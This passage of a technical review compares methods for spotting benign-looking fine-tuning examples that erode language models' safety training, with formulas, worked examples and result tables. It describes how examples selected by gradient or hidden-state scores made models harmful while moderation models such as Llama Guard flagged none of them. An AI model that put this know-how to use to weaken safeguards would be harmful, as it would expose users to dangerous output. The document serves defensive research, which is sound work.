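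On this account, Hsiung and colleagues' result is compatible with LARF, which treats closeness to refusals as a sign of safety. LARF's score compares an example's closeness to harmful references with its closeness to refusals, so similarity in subject matter largely cancels out. An example with a compliant answer may therefore resemble safety-training data because of its subject and still be closer to the harmful references than to the refusals.

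The result is difficult to turn into a filter. It concerns whole datasets, and the same relationship may not hold between examples within a dataset. Datasets that differ in similarity to the safety-training data may also differ in style, length or difficulty. Measuring similarity also requires the safety-training data, which developers of open models rarely publish in full.

### Outliers by gradient size

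Guan and colleagues also describe the examples that damage safety as outliers, but they do not measure distance between hidden states. Their score, Self-Inf, uses the same approximation as gradient matching but multiplies the candidate's gradient by itself instead of by that of a harmful example:

$$\text{Self-Inf}(z)=\nabla\ell(z;\theta)\cdot\nabla\ell(z;\theta)=\|\nabla\ell(z;\theta)\|^2$$

This is the squared length of the gradient. It estimates how much one training step on an example would reduce the loss on that same example, and it needs no reference examples.

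For the last weight matrix and a single token, the Self-Inf score equals ‖**p** − **y**‖²‖**h**‖², where **p** holds the model's probabilities for the next token, **y** marks the token in the training data, and **h** is the input to the matrix. With only two possible tokens, if the model gives the correct one a probability of 0.9, the first factor is 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02. If it gives the correct token a probability of 0.1, the factor is 0.9² + 0.9² = 1.62, which is 81 times as large. A high score therefore tends to indicate a response to which the model gave low probability, so the score is more like a measure of distance from the model's own answer than of distance from the centre of the dataset.

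Over 90% of the top 100 examples by raw score had exceptionally short responses, such as "Moon River" for a question about which Henry Mancini record won a Grammy. This may be because training usually averages the loss over all the tokens in a response. The gradients for different tokens partly cancel each other in a long response, but little cancels in a response of one or two tokens.

Short answers damage safety even without the score. Guan and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 randomly chosen examples with responses of fewer than four tokens, and the model became very harmful on requests about illegal activity. Asked to recommend an addictive medicine, a model trained on one-token answers replied "Cocaine." Safety training mainly affects the first few tokens of an answer, and short responses train only those tokens. But these models were also of little use for anything else, so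 Guan and colleagues adjusted the score to favour longer responses:

$$\text{Self-Inf-N}(z)=\log(\text{Self-Inf}(z)+1)+\log(\text{length}+1)$$

Adding the logarithms of the two quantities ranks examples the same way as multiplying the quantities. A one-token answer now needs a Self-Inf about 100 times that of a 200-token answer to receive the same score.

Llama-2-7B-Chat was fine-tuned on the 100 highest-scored examples, and GPT-4 graded its answers to HEx-PHI prompts from 1 (safe) to 5 (very harmful). The original model averaged 1.18, and training on 100 openly harmful examples raised the average to 3.55.

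| Training examples | Alpaca | Dolly |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Whole dataset | 1.38 | 1.61 |
| 100 random | 1.13 | 1.21 |
| 100 chosen by gradient matching | 3.52 | 3.40 |
| 100 chosen by Self-Inf-N | 3.47 | 3.71 |

Self-Inf-N did about as well as gradient matching without using any harmful reference examples. The examples it chose also weakened the safety of other models. Qwen2-7B-Instruct's average harmfulness was 3.22 after training on Self-Inf-N's selection and 1.63 after training on random examples. Three moderation models, including Llama Guard, flagged none of the selected examples, though they flagged 91 to 95 of 100 openly harmful ones. Replacing 1% of a set of 2,000 Dolly examples with selected ones noticeably increased harmfulness, especially with small batches.

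The damage also persisted through further training. After Guan and colleagues fine-tuned the weakened Llama-2 on 2,000 clinical questions, its average was between 2.78 and 3.39, depending on the learning rate. The average was between 1.62 and 2.13 when gradient matching had chosen the 100 examples for the earlier fine-tuning, and 1.31 for a model trained only on the clinical questions.

These results show that the highest-scored examples are dangerous, but the reasoning behind the score is weaker. Guan and colleagues argue that harmful examples lie outside an aligned model's normal range, so benign outliers may push the model towards harm. But most outliers may be harmless, even if all harmful examples are outliers. A response can also be an outlier because it contains a new fact or follows an unfamiliar format.

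### Whether the findings conflict

SAFT's results suggest that examples far from the rest of their dataset are risky, while Hsiung and colleagues' results suggest that examples close to the safety-training data are risky. The same example can be both. In a file of knitting patterns, a question about opening a locked car without a key is far from the other examples and may also be close to safety-training requests about car theft. If the answer gives direct instructions where the model would have hesitated, the example's gradient is probably large as well, so all three measures would flag it.

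The measures can disagree on other examples. "Moon River" has a large gradient, but it would be near the centre of a file of trivia questions, and it has no obvious connection to safety training. In a file of mostly questions about crime, a compliant answer to one of them would be ordinary by SAFT's measure, although it would resemble the safety-training data. No experiment has scored the same dataset with all three measures and compared the examples selected, so it is unclear how often they agree.

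The findings on length conflict more directly, since the raw Self-Inf score chose very short answers and LARF's riskiest examples had unusually long ones. Both kinds might weaken refusals by changing how an answer begins. A one-word reply trains the model to answer immediately, and a long list trains it to begin with "1." instead of an apology. If so, a filter that removed only long responses or only short ones would miss part of the problem.

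Filtering by gradient size may also remove useful data. People fine-tune a model to teach it something it does not already do, and the examples it predicts least well may teach it the most. Guan and colleagues tested whether the examples they scored highest cause damage, but they did not test whether removing those examples protects a model or lowers its performance on the new task.

The direction of the gradient may be a better guide, because it can separate learning a new skill from learning to comply with harmful requests. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) scores examples by how closely their gradients align with those of harmful behaviour. GCG, an attack that adds an optimised string to each request, had a success rate up to 22% lower on models trained on the filtered dataset, SafeTulu, than on models trained on the unfiltered data. The SafeTulu models' general abilities mostly stayed the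 same or improved. Unlike Self-Inf, this method requires someone to choose which harmful behaviour to compare against.

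## Mean vectors, subspaces and agreement between models

An example's closeness to harmful references is a poor guide to its risk unless the filter also considers closeness to refusals. Li and colleagues tested this by dropping the refusal half of LARF's two-sided score and ranking the data only by cosine similarity to the harmful mean. They then repeated their selection test on Llama-3, Llama-3.1 and Qwen2.5. The new ranking was worse at both ends, because the 1,000 highest-scored examples did less damage than under the two-sided score and the 1,000 lowest-scored did significantly more.

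Filtering with a one-sided score can be worse than not filtering. Wu, Qi and colleagues (2026) compared four scores in *DataShield: Uncovering Risky Fine-Tuning Data Across LLMs Through Consensus Subspace Alignment*, which introduces the consensus-subspace filter and is unrelated to the compliance-shift filter. For each score, they removed the highest-scoring fifth of Dolly and fine-tuned three models on the rest. The table gives the ASR on HEx-PHI, counting an answer as harmful if GPT-4o graded it 4 or 5 out of 5.

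| Score used for removal | Qwen3-4B | Phi-3-medium | Gemma-3-12B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (train on everything) | 34.6% | 64.5% | 31.2% |
| Random removal | 27.2% | 61.8% | 22.7% |
| Harmful references only | 37.8% | 54.3% | 37.2% |
| Refusals only | 26.2% | 42.7% | 29.4% |
| Harmful mean against refusal mean | 19.3% | 28.1% | 18.1% |
| Harmful subspace against refusal subspace | 7.6% | 19.1% | 5.5% |

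Removing the examples closest to the harmful references left Qwen3 and Gemma-3 less safe than training on all the data. This is likely because a one-sided score, which uses only one set of references, mostly measures what harmful answers and refusals have in common, so filtering by it may remove examples that would have helped preserve refusals. Using only refusals worked better but was still worse than random removal on Gemma-3. Both two-sided scores, which use harmful answers and refusals, did much better than random removal on all three models.

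The gain from replacing means with subspaces is harder to interpret. The three figures for the comparison of means, and the three corresponding HarmBench figures, are identical to those Wu and colleagues report for LARF in their main results. They may therefore be results for LARF itself, which uses one layer of one model, whereas the consensus-subspace filter uses three layers in each of three models. If so, the drop from 19.3% to 7.6% on Qwen3 reflects the extra layers and models as well as the use of subspaces.

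### From a mean to a subspace

Averaging the references can hide the directions in which they differ. Suppose there are two harmful references, (1, 1, 0) and (1, −1, 0). Their mean is (1, 0, 0), so the candidate (0, 1, 0) has a cosine similarity of 0 with it and looks unrelated. But the candidate lies in the plane spanned by the two references.

A subspace score measures how much of a candidate lies in such a plane, or in its equivalent with more dimensions. Wu and colleagues use paired references like LARF's. For the *n* harmful answers, and separately for the *n* refusals, they compute the second-moment matrix of the hidden states **h**<sub>i</sub>, after scaling each one to length 1:

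$$\mathbf{S}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{h}_i\mathbf{h}_i^{\top}$$

The eigenvectors of this matrix are perpendicular directions, and each one's eigenvalue gives the average squared projection of the references onto it. Wu and colleagues keep the *d* directions with the largest eigenvalues as the columns of a matrix **U**. A candidate's alignment with the subspace is its squared projected length divided by its squared length,

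$$\phi(\mathbf{h},\mathbf{U})=\frac{\|\mathbf{U}\mathbf{U}^{\top}\mathbf{h}\|^2}{\|\mathbf{h}\|^2}$$

which is 1 if the candidate lies wholly inside the subspace and 0 if it is perpendicular to it. The risk score is the alignment with the harmful subspace minus the alignment with the refusal subspace:

$$\text{score}(\mathbf{h})=\phi(\mathbf{h},\mathbf{U}_{\text{unsafe}})-\phi(\mathbf{h},\mathbf{U}_{\text{safe}})$$

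In the example above, the two leading directions are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), so the candidate (0, 1, 0) has an alignment of 1. If the refusals are (1, 0, 1) and (1, 0, −1), their mean is also (1, 0, 0), so LARF's two-sided cosine score is 0 for every candidate. The refusal subspace contains the first and third coordinates, which gives (0, 1, 0) a subspace score of 1 and (0, 0, 1) a score of −1. The candidate (1, 0, 0) scores 0 because it lies in both subspaces.

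The mean still has a strong influence on the subspace. Writing **μ** for the mean of the references and **C** for their covariance matrix, which describes how they vary around it,

$$\mathbf{S}=\boldsymbol{\mu}\boldsymbol{\mu}^{\top}+\mathbf{C}$$

If the references have much in common, the first term dominates and the leading eigenvector points in nearly the same direction as the mean. The remaining directions then describe variation among harmful answers, perhaps between topics or between ways of complying.

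Subspaces also lose some information that a mean preserves. The squared length is the same for **h** and −**h**, so opposite ends of a direction get the same score. A subspace also contains every combination of its directions, including many that don't resemble any actual harmful example.

Using too many directions can even erase the difference between the two groups. For example, if the harmful references are (1, 1) and (1, 2) and the refusals are (1, −1) and (1, −2), the means, (1, 1.5) and (1, −1.5), separate the groups easily. The subspace score also separates them when it uses one direction for each group, and gives the candidate (1, 1) a score of about 0.9. With two directions for each group, both subspaces fill the whole plane, so every candidate scores 0.

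### Sixteen directions or one

Wu and colleagues found that the ASR first fell as they added directions and then rose again, with the best results at 16 per subspace. They attribute the rise to directions that reflect noise or the task, and the loss of contrast in the last example may also contribute. They chose 16 directions based on this test, which used the same two datasets as their main experiments, so the main results may slightly overstate the method's performance.

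SAFT, by contrast, works best with a single direction. Choi and colleagues found that with 16 directions its AUROC was only 0.579, not far above chance. The two results are compatible because the methods fit their directions to different data. SAFT uses the unlabelled file that it is filtering, where later directions may capture topic or length instead of harm. The consensus-subspace filter fits separate directions to harmful answers and to refusals. Because both groups respond to the same requests, differences in topic should appear in both subspaces and largely cancel out. The results also measure different things, since SAFT's AUROC measures agreement with labels, while the consensus-subspace test measures the model's safety after fine-tuning.

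The two subspaces overlap a great deal on ordinary data. The score can range from −1 to 1, but it averaged only 0.029 on Dolly, and a score of 0.043 was enough to put an example in the riskiest fifth. On average, the harmful subspace therefore captures only about 3 percentage points more of an example's squared length than the refusal subspace does. Zero is not a natural boundary between safe and risky data, because the typical harmless-looking example scores above it.

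Such overlap is consistent with *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (2025), which reports no linear subspace, in either weights or activations, that captures only safety behaviour. This is a serious problem for defences that try to project unsafe learning out of a fine-tuned model while keeping useful learning. A filter needs less separation between the two, because it only has to rank examples in roughly the right order. But if the directions that mark harmful answers also help to make answers useful, the filter will discard some of the most useful training data.

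### Comparing whole distributions

*Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning via Push-Pull Distributional Alignment* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) also avoids reducing the references to a mean. Its method, Safety Optimal Transport (SOT), compares the whole dataset with all the references at once.

Optimal transport measures the smallest total cost of turning one distribution into another, where the cost of moving weight increases with distance. Suppose two safe references lie at 0 and 10 on a line, each with half the total weight, and there are candidates at 0, 5 and 10. The candidate at 5 matches the mean of the references exactly, but all its weight would have to move a distance of 5 to reach them. Weight split equally between the candidates at 0 and 10 would not have to move at all. Optimal transport therefore favours those two, whereas a comparison of means would favour the candidate at 5.

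SOT gives each candidate a weight *w*<sub>i</sub>, with the weights adding up to 1, and adjusts the weights to minimise

$$(1-\lambda)\,\mathrm{OT}(P(\mathbf{w}),Q)-\lambda\,\mathrm{OT}(P(\mathbf{w}),M)$$

Here *P*(**w**) is the weighted dataset, *Q* is the set of safe references, *M* is the set of harmful references, and OT is the transport cost. The first term pulls the dataset towards the safe references, and the second pushes it away from the harmful ones. Wang, Li and colleagues set λ to 0.5 and use the cosine distance between final-layer hidden states as the cost of moving weight. They use 5,000 examples from BeaverTails as harmful references and 50 trusted examples from the user's task as safe references.

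SOT then drops the fifth of the examples with the lowest weights, and uses the weights of the others to scale how much each one counts in training. Wang, Li and colleagues tested these steps separately by fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 5,000 examples from SlimOrca, a general instruction dataset, after replacing 10% of them with harmful conversations. The table gives the share of answers to unseen malicious requests that another language model judged harmful.

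| Version | Harmful answers |
| --- | --- |
| No filter | 42.6% |
| Random removal | 36.0% |
| Full SOT | 19.7% |
| Discarding without reweighting | 20.5% |
| Reweighting without discarding | 37.7% |
| Safe references only | 22.4% |
| Harmful references only | 44.1% |
| Safe references from BeaverTails instead of the task | 54.3% |

Almost all of the benefit comes from discarding examples. The learned weights average 0.77 for harmful examples and 1.01 for safe ones, where 1 is the overall average, so reweighting alone still gives harmful examples about three quarters of the influence of safe ones.

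Using only harmful references was slightly worse than using no filter, as it was for Qwen3 and Gemma-3 in the comparison by Wu and colleagues. Using only safe references did nearly as well as the full method, but SOT's safe references are ordinary examples of the task, whereas those in LARF and the consensus-subspace filter are refusals of harmful requests. Closeness to SOT's safe references therefore mainly shows that an example belongs in the dataset. Filtering by it should work well when the harmful examples come from a different source, as they did in this test.

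Using safe examples from BeaverTails as the references, instead of examples from the task, made the model less safe than fine-tuning without a filter. A plausible reason is that BeaverTails questions often concern sensitive subjects even when their answers are safe, so SOT may have given more weight to harmful conversations on similar subjects. An operator therefore can't assume that one set of safe references will work for every task.

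How well a method finds harmful examples doesn't fully explain the results either. SAFT and the version of SOT with only safe references were about equally good at this, and both ranked most of the harmful examples in the riskiest fifth of the data. Yet the share of harmful answers was 39.5% after filtering with SAFT and 22.4% with that version of SOT. Reweighting has little effect by itself, so the gap might come from which harmless examples each method removed, or from how the researchers ran SAFT.

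### Averaging the scores of three models

A filter based on one model's hidden states may pick up that model's quirks. Wu and colleagues scored the same data with four models and found that the selected examples differed. Of the examples that at least one of two models placed in its riskiest fifth, both did so for an average of 51% on Alpaca and 42% on Dolly. Two random fifths would overlap by only 11% on this measure, though Wu and colleagues describe the overlap they found as low. The order of the examples was much less consistent between models, with average rank correlations of 0.08 on Alpaca and 0.22 on Dolly.

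The models also tended to flag different kinds of task in the Dolly dataset. Llama-3 and Qwen2.5 mostly flagged general questions and brainstorming. Mistral flagged more examples that extract information from a given text, a kind of task the compliance-shift filter rated among the safest. Gemma-2 flagged more summaries.

The consensus-subspace filter averages the scores from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct. It doesn't average their hidden states, because the coordinates of one model's vectors have no fixed relation to those of another's. Each model has its own harmful and refusal subspaces, but the final scores all lie between −1 and 1. For instance, a training example with scores of 0.06, 0.03 and 0.00 has an average of 0.03.

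The filter's effectiveness depends heavily on how it combines the three models' scores. Averaged over four target models and two tests, the ASR after filtering Dolly was 14.2% with the mean score, 25.7% with the highest and 29.5% with the lowest. Using the lowest score, which worked worst, amounts to requiring all three models to agree that an example is risky. LARF's average in the same setting was 26.0%, so subspaces and extra models gave almost no advantage over LARF unless the filter averaged the scores.

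Averaging may work better because it cancels errors that the models don't share, whereas the highest or lowest score is often the one with the largest error. The models' scores may also vary by different amounts, so one model could supply most of the highest or lowest scores. Even so, a gap of more than 11 points is surprisingly large for three sets of scores that overlap this much, and the experiment is worth repeating. Adding Gemma-2-9B as a fourth scoring model lowered the average ASR on HEx-PHI only from 13.4% to 13.1%.

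### Results on models that did not score the data

The main purpose of averaging is to filter a dataset once and reuse it for other models. Wu and colleagues removed the riskiest fifth of Alpaca and of Dolly, then used LoRA to fine-tune four models that were not involved in the scoring. The table gives each model's ASR averaged over both datasets and over HEx-PHI and HarmBench. The LARF and SOT scores also came from models other than the one being fine-tuned.

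| Fine-tuned model | No filter | Random removal | LARF | SOT | Consensus-subspace filter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Phi-3-medium | 70% | 66% | 31% | 30% | 21% |
| Qwen3-4B | 37% | 32% | 23% | 22% | 12% |
| Gemma-2-27B | 53% | 46% | 27% | 26% | 17% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 31% | 26% | 18% | 17% | 9% |

The consensus-subspace filter did best on every model. Its overall average was 15.1%, compared with 23.7% for SOT, the closest competitor, and 48.0% without a filter. The paper's abstract claims a 14.6% reduction compared with the best existing filters. That figure matches the gap to SEAL, which averaged 29.7%, but the lead over SOT is only 8.6 percentage points.

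Random removal lowered the average to 42.4%, so a small part of the improvement doesn't depend on which examples the filter chose. The comparison leaves out the models' ASR before fine-tuning, so it's unclear how much of the remaining 15.1% the fine-tuning data caused. Qwen3 belongs to the same family as one of the scoring models and is therefore not a fully independent test of the filter.

LARF and SOT did better when they scored Dolly with the model that was about to be fine-tuned. LARF's average ASR fell from 26.0% to 21.9%, and SOT's from 24.6% to 20.4%. The consensus-subspace filter still had the lowest average, 14.2%, without using that model. But on Phi-3, its lead over SOT was less than a percentage point on both tests. The choice of scoring model also matters for filters that use only one. In another experiment on the same four targets, LARF's average ASR was 28.4% with scores from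 Qwen2.5 and 31.6% with scores from Mistral.

The filter also beat random removal when Wu and colleagues trained all the weights instead of using LoRA. This is reassuring because the compliance-shift filter was tested only with LoRA. After full fine-tuning on Dolly, Qwen3-4B had an ASR of 8.5% on HEx-PHI with the filter and 35.8% with random removal. Llama-3-70B, fine-tuned on the same dataset, had ASRs of 32.7% and 52.1%, respectively. The benefit was smaller on CodeAlpaca, a set of programming tasks, where the filter beat random removal by 7 to 13 points across the four target models.

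These effects are much larger than the 19-point drop that the compliance-shift filter achieved on Dolly. The models, tests and training settings all differ, so the comparison doesn't show that the consensus-subspace filter is better. LARF also performs far better in the table above than one might expect from the Dolly result, which suggests that much of the difference comes from the experimental setting.

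### Masking parts of a response

Wu and colleagues also tested a version that keeps every example but leaves the riskiest parts of the responses out of the training loss. The model still reads those parts as context but doesn't learn to produce them. The filter splits each response at spaces, line breaks and punctuation before tokenization, so the same mask can work for models with different tokenizers.

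A hidden state reflects everything before it, so one risky phrase can raise the scores of harmless words that follow. To locate where the risk enters, the filter subtracts the preceding token's score. With *q*<sub>t</sub> for the subspace score at token *t*, the increase is

$$\Delta q_t=\tfrac{1}{2}(q_t-q_{t-1})$$

If the scores of four successive tokens are 0.02, 0.30, 0.28 and 0.29, the last three all look risky. Half the change from the previous token is 0.14, −0.01 and 0.005 for those three, so only the second token stands out. A segment's score is the largest of these values among its tokens, averaged over the three scoring models, and the filter masks the highest-scoring fifth of segments.

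Masking gave an average ASR of 14.9% on the four target models, almost the same as removing whole examples. TOSS, an existing method that masks individual tokens, averaged 43.8%, partly because its masks had to be transferred between models. On Dolly, its average fell from 44.9% to 25.4% when it could use the model being fine-tuned, compared with 15.6% for the segment masks. Subtracting the preceding score seems to help, as it lowered the ASR on HarmBench from 14.1% to 9.4% in a separate test. But 9.4% is lower than any HarmBench result for masking in the main experiment, so the two tests must have used different settings.

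The masked words often have no obvious connection with harm. In one example, a user asks the model to extract the names of a venture capital firm's partners from a passage, and the filter masks several of the surnames in the answer. Training on those names might weaken refusals indirectly, but the experiments measure only the combined effect of masking a fifth of all segments, so they don't show whether the filter masked the risky words in this answer.

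## Which layers and token positions carry the signal

The examples a filter removes depend on which layer's hidden states the operator reads. Li and colleagues ranked the same data with LARF's two-sided score at successive layers and compared the 1,000 riskiest examples from each. The lists from deeper layers became increasingly similar, while the list from the layer that LARF uses shared fewer examples with the others.

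Each layer adds its results to the vector it receives instead of replacing it. If **r**<sub>l</sub> is the vector that enters layer *l*, *A*<sub>l</sub> is the layer's attention module and *F*<sub>l</sub> is its feed-forward module, the vector that leaves is

$$\mathbf{r}_{l+1}=\mathbf{r}_l+A_l(\mathbf{r}_l)+F_l\big(\mathbf{r}_l+A_l(\mathbf{r}_l)\big)$$

Information that one layer adds stays in the vector until a later layer cancels it, so neighbouring layers hold much the same information. Choi and colleagues suggest that the first few layers gradually gather information about the context, and the last ones condense it to predict the next word. If so, harmfulness should be easiest to read from the layers in between.

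The search for safety layers goes back to *Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2025), by a different team from LARF's. According to Zhang and colleagues, it compares a model's hidden states for different types of prompt to trace how safety concepts develop across layers. LARF uses the paper's test, which counts refusals of harmless requests, and follows it in treating the early layers as insensitive to safety.

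### LARF's scaling test

LARF selects a layer by slightly changing the strength of each one and counting how often the model then refuses. The test uses 110 harmless instructions that contain a dangerous-sounding verb, such as a request for ways to kill time. An uncensored version of Llama-3.1 wrote them, and Li and colleagues removed any that were clearly harmful. The number of refusals can rise or fall on these borderline prompts, whereas it has little room to rise on clearly harmful requests or to fall on clearly harmless ones.

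The operator multiplies the attention and feed-forward weights of layer *l* by 1 + α and counts the refusals, *c*<sub>l</sub><sup>+</sup>. The operator then restores the weights, multiplies them by 1 − α and counts again, which gives *c*<sub>l</sub><sup>−</sup>. The layer's score is

$$k_l=\max_{\alpha\in\{0.1,\,0.2\}}\frac{c_l^{+}(\alpha)-c_l^{-}(\alpha)}{\alpha}$$

Suppose strengthening a layer by 10% gives 60 refusals and weakening it by 10% gives 40, while the same changes at 20% give 75 and 30. The two ratios are (60 − 40)/0.1 = 200 and (75 − 30)/0.2 = 225, and the layer's score is the larger one, 225. LARF uses the output of the highest-scoring layer.

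Llama-3's highest score was 370, which means a difference of 37 refusals if it came from the 10% change, or 74 if it came from the 20% change. Either is a large share of the 110 prompts. The highest scores for Mistral-v0.2 and Phi-3-mini were only 140 and 150, so the choice of layer in those models depends on 14 to 30 answers.

A 20% change to a layer's weights can change the signal by more than 20%, because Li and colleagues scale all the main weight matrices in the layer and the signal passes through several of them in turn. Two matrices scaled by 1.2 multiply it by 1.44. When α exceeded 0.2, many layers behaved erratically, which Li and colleagues attribute to confusion in the model. This could distort the scores, because the test identifies refusals by phrases such as "I cannot" or "Sorry" in the first 32 tokens. If weakening a layer makes the model write nonsense, the test counts fewer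 refusals and the layer looks more important for safety than it is.

The formula covers every layer, but Li and colleagues tested only layer 11 and above. Llama-3 has 21 such layers, and testing each with two values of α and two directions of change takes 84 runs through the 110 prompts. Zhang and colleagues criticise LARF for needing this much computation and a specially built set of prompts. However, the operator runs the test only once per model, and the 9,240 answers it requires are all very short.

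The consensus-subspace filter of Wu and colleagues uses the same test but ignores the sign of *c*<sub>l</sub><sup>+</sup> − *c*<sub>l</sub><sup>−</sup>. A layer can therefore rank highly even if strengthening it makes the model refuse less, whereas LARF would never choose such a layer. Ignoring the sign did not change the top-ranked layer for Llama-3 or Qwen2.5.

### The compliance-shift filter's variance ratio

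Zhang and colleagues choose a layer without changing any weights or generating any text. They use the 100 pairs of harmful answers and refusals that define the compliance direction, and look for the layer where the two groups are most distinct along it. Their score for layer *l* is

$$\mathrm{CAS}(l)=\frac{\mathbf{v}_l^{\top}\mathbf{S}_l^{\text{inter}}\mathbf{v}_l}{\mathbf{v}_l^{\top}\big(\mathbf{S}_l^{\text{inter}}+\mathbf{S}_l^{\text{intra}}\big)\mathbf{v}_l}$$

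Here **v**<sub>l</sub> is the compliance direction at that layer. The matrix **S**<sub>l</sub><sup>inter</sup> measures how far the two group averages lie from the overall average, and **S**<sub>l</sub><sup>intra</sup> measures how far the examples lie from their own group's average. The score is the share of the total variance along **v**<sub>l</sub> that comes from the difference between the groups.

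If two harmful answers have projections of 4 and 6 and two refusals have projections of 0 and 2, the group averages are 5 and 1, and the overall average is 3. Each group's average is 2 away from the overall average, so the variation between groups, summed over the four examples, is 4 × 2² = 16. Each example is 1 away from its own group's average, so the variation within groups is 4 × 1² = 4. The score is 16/20, or 0.8. If the harmful answers were at 1 and 9 and the refusals at −3 and 5, the averages would be the same, but the variation within groups would be 4 × 4² = 64 and the score would be 16/80, or 0.2.

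The calculation needs one pass through the model for each of the 200 reference examples, which takes far less computation than the scaling test. But it uses the same examples to find the direction and to measure how well it separates them, which inflates the score. With 4,000 independent coordinates and 100 examples per group, random vectors would score about 0.95, because the difference between the two groups' averages always points from one group towards the other. The coordinates of real hidden states are strongly correlated, so the inflation is smaller, but it may differ between layers and so affect which layer scores highest. Computing the direction from half of the pairs and the score from the other half would avoid the problem.

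The scaling test measures how much a layer's weights affect refusals, while the variance ratio measures how clearly the layer's output separates compliance from refusal. The two measures may be highest at different layers, because the information that a sensitive layer adds can remain readable in the outputs of many later layers.

### Where the chosen layers lie

The table uses each paper's layer numbering. It lists the consensus-subspace filter's layers in order of sensitivity. For SAFT, it lists the layer where the method best detected harmful examples.

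| Model | Total layers | LARF | Compliance-shift filter | Consensus-subspace filter | SAFT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3-8B | 32 | 13 | 14 | 13, 16, 20 | – |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 13 | 14 | – | – |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28 | 18 | 19 | 18, 20, 23 | – |
| Mistral-7B | 32 | 16 (v0.2) | – | 16, 12, 13 (v0.3) | – |
| Llama-2-7B | 32 | – | – | – | about 15 |

LARF and the compliance-shift filter may use the same layers. Li and colleagues count from 0, so their layer 13 is the fourteenth. Zhang and colleagues do not state where they start, but their layer number is one higher for all three models. They may count from 1, or follow a common software convention that stores the input to the first layer as entry 0 and its output as entry 1. In either case, both methods would use identical hidden states, even though these were selected with different data and criteria. Otherwise, the hidden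 states come from adjacent layers and are likely to be similar anyway.

The signal lies only roughly in the middle of the model. The layer LARF uses is 44% of the way through Llama-3 but 68% of the way through Qwen2.5. In Phi-3-mini, it is layer 21 of 32. In Gemma-2-9B, Wu and colleagues found layer 29 of 42 to be the most sensitive. An operator who switches to a new model therefore has to select the layer again.

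The scaling test doesn't show a single block of safety layers either. Wu and colleagues found that the five most sensitive layers in Llama-3 were 13, 16, 20, 26 and 19. If one block controlled refusals, layers 14 and 15 should have ranked highly too. The influence on refusals may be spread over the second half of the model, or the test may be too noisy to rank layers reliably below first place. The top result looks fairly stable, since layer 16 ranked first in two versions of Mistral.

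LARF did not test layers 0 to 10, so its results cannot show that early layers are unsuitable. Other evidence suggests that omitting them lost little. Zhang and colleagues computed their ratio for all layers and chose middle layers for the Llama models. Choi and colleagues found that SAFT detected harmful examples better from the bottom layers to the middle, and slightly worse after that.

### Whether the chosen layer finds the most damaging examples

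A sensitive layer is useful only if a filter can use its hidden states to identify examples that damage safety. Li and colleagues tested this by ranking Alpaca with each of layers 11 to 31 of Llama-3 and fine-tuning the model on the 1,000 highest-scored examples from each ranking. The examples from layer 13, the layer picked by the scaling test, gave the highest ASR on DirectHarm4, HarmBench and HEx-PHI. A random choice would pick the best of the 21 layers only about one time in 21, so this is reasonable evidence for the test. But it comes from one model and one dataset, and the sweep did not include the lowest-scored examples.

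Zhang and colleagues ran a broader sweep with the compliance-shift filter. They ranked the Dolly examples at different layers of Llama-3, Llama-3.1 and Qwen2.5, then fine-tuned each model separately on the 1,000 highest-scored and the 1,000 lowest-scored examples. Training on the highest-scored examples sharply raised the ASR, while training on the lowest-scored ones preserved safety. They conclude that their ratio helps find the best layer efficiently. Li and colleagues claim that layer 13 came first on every test, but Zhang and colleagues do not claim this for their chosen layer.

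In SAFT's layer sweep, Choi and colleagues measured how well each layer of Llama-2 separated harmful pairs from benign ones in BeaverTails data with 30% harmful examples. They did not fine-tune a model on the data selected at each layer. The middle layers were best for finding examples that people had labelled harmful, but a different layer might be better for finding harmless-looking examples that weaken refusals.

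Li and colleagues also measured the average similarity of Alpaca examples to LARF's two reference means at each layer. In Llama-3.1 and Qwen2.5, both similarities were lowest at the chosen layer and rose in later layers. They take this as a sign that the model strengthens safety-related features from that point. A simpler possibility is that both similarities fall wherever the model separates requests by subject, because all the references contain harmful requests and nearly all Alpaca requests are harmless. A filter depends on the difference between the two similarities, which can stay the same while both fall.

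Fine-tuning affects the chosen layer differently across models. Li and colleagues compared its hidden states for DirectHarm4 requests before and after training. In the Llama models, training on the lowest-scored examples changed the hidden states little, while training on the highest-scored ones changed them markedly. In Qwen2.5, they shifted in both cases, even though the lowest-scored examples had not made the model much less safe. Li and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between the training data and the original model. A shift at this layer is therefore not enough to show that a model has lost its safety training.

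Reading several layers at once would reduce the risk of choosing a bad one. The consensus-subspace filter joins the hidden states from its three layers end to end and scales the combined vector to length 1, which gives more influence to layers with longer vectors. If the three vectors have lengths of 10, 10 and 20, their squared lengths are 100, 100 and 400, so the third layer supplies two thirds of the combined squared length. Hidden states usually grow longer with depth, so the deepest of the three layers would have the most influence. Scaling each layer's vector to the same length before joining the vectors would give all three layers equal influence.

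Wu and colleagues compared their three layers with the single most sensitive layer, the five most sensitive, and the model's final layer. They made this comparison only for the version of the filter that masks parts of responses. Using three layers was competitive on all the target models, but using one or five did better on some tests. The gain from using several layers is evidently too small to appear consistently.

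### What each token position can reflect

The operator must also decide which tokens to read. The filters make quite different choices.

| Filter | Hidden states used | Text that can affect them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Refusal-Teacher | Last token of the request | The request |
| SAFT | Start of the response | The request and almost none of the response |
| LARF and consensus-subspace filter | End of the response | The whole example |
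| Compliance-shift filter | Average over the response, minus the last token of the prompt | The whole example |

The first two positions suit the search for harmful requests but miss damage that comes from the response.

The hidden state at the end of the response can depend on everything before it but doesn't necessarily retain all that information. The model uses each hidden state mainly to predict the next token, and after the last word of a finished answer, that token is the end marker, whatever the answer was about. The final layer's output there may contain little information about the content, which would be a reason to read a middle layer instead. Enough information can still remain for a filter to work, since He and colleagues used the final layer at this position to find highly damaging Alpaca examples.

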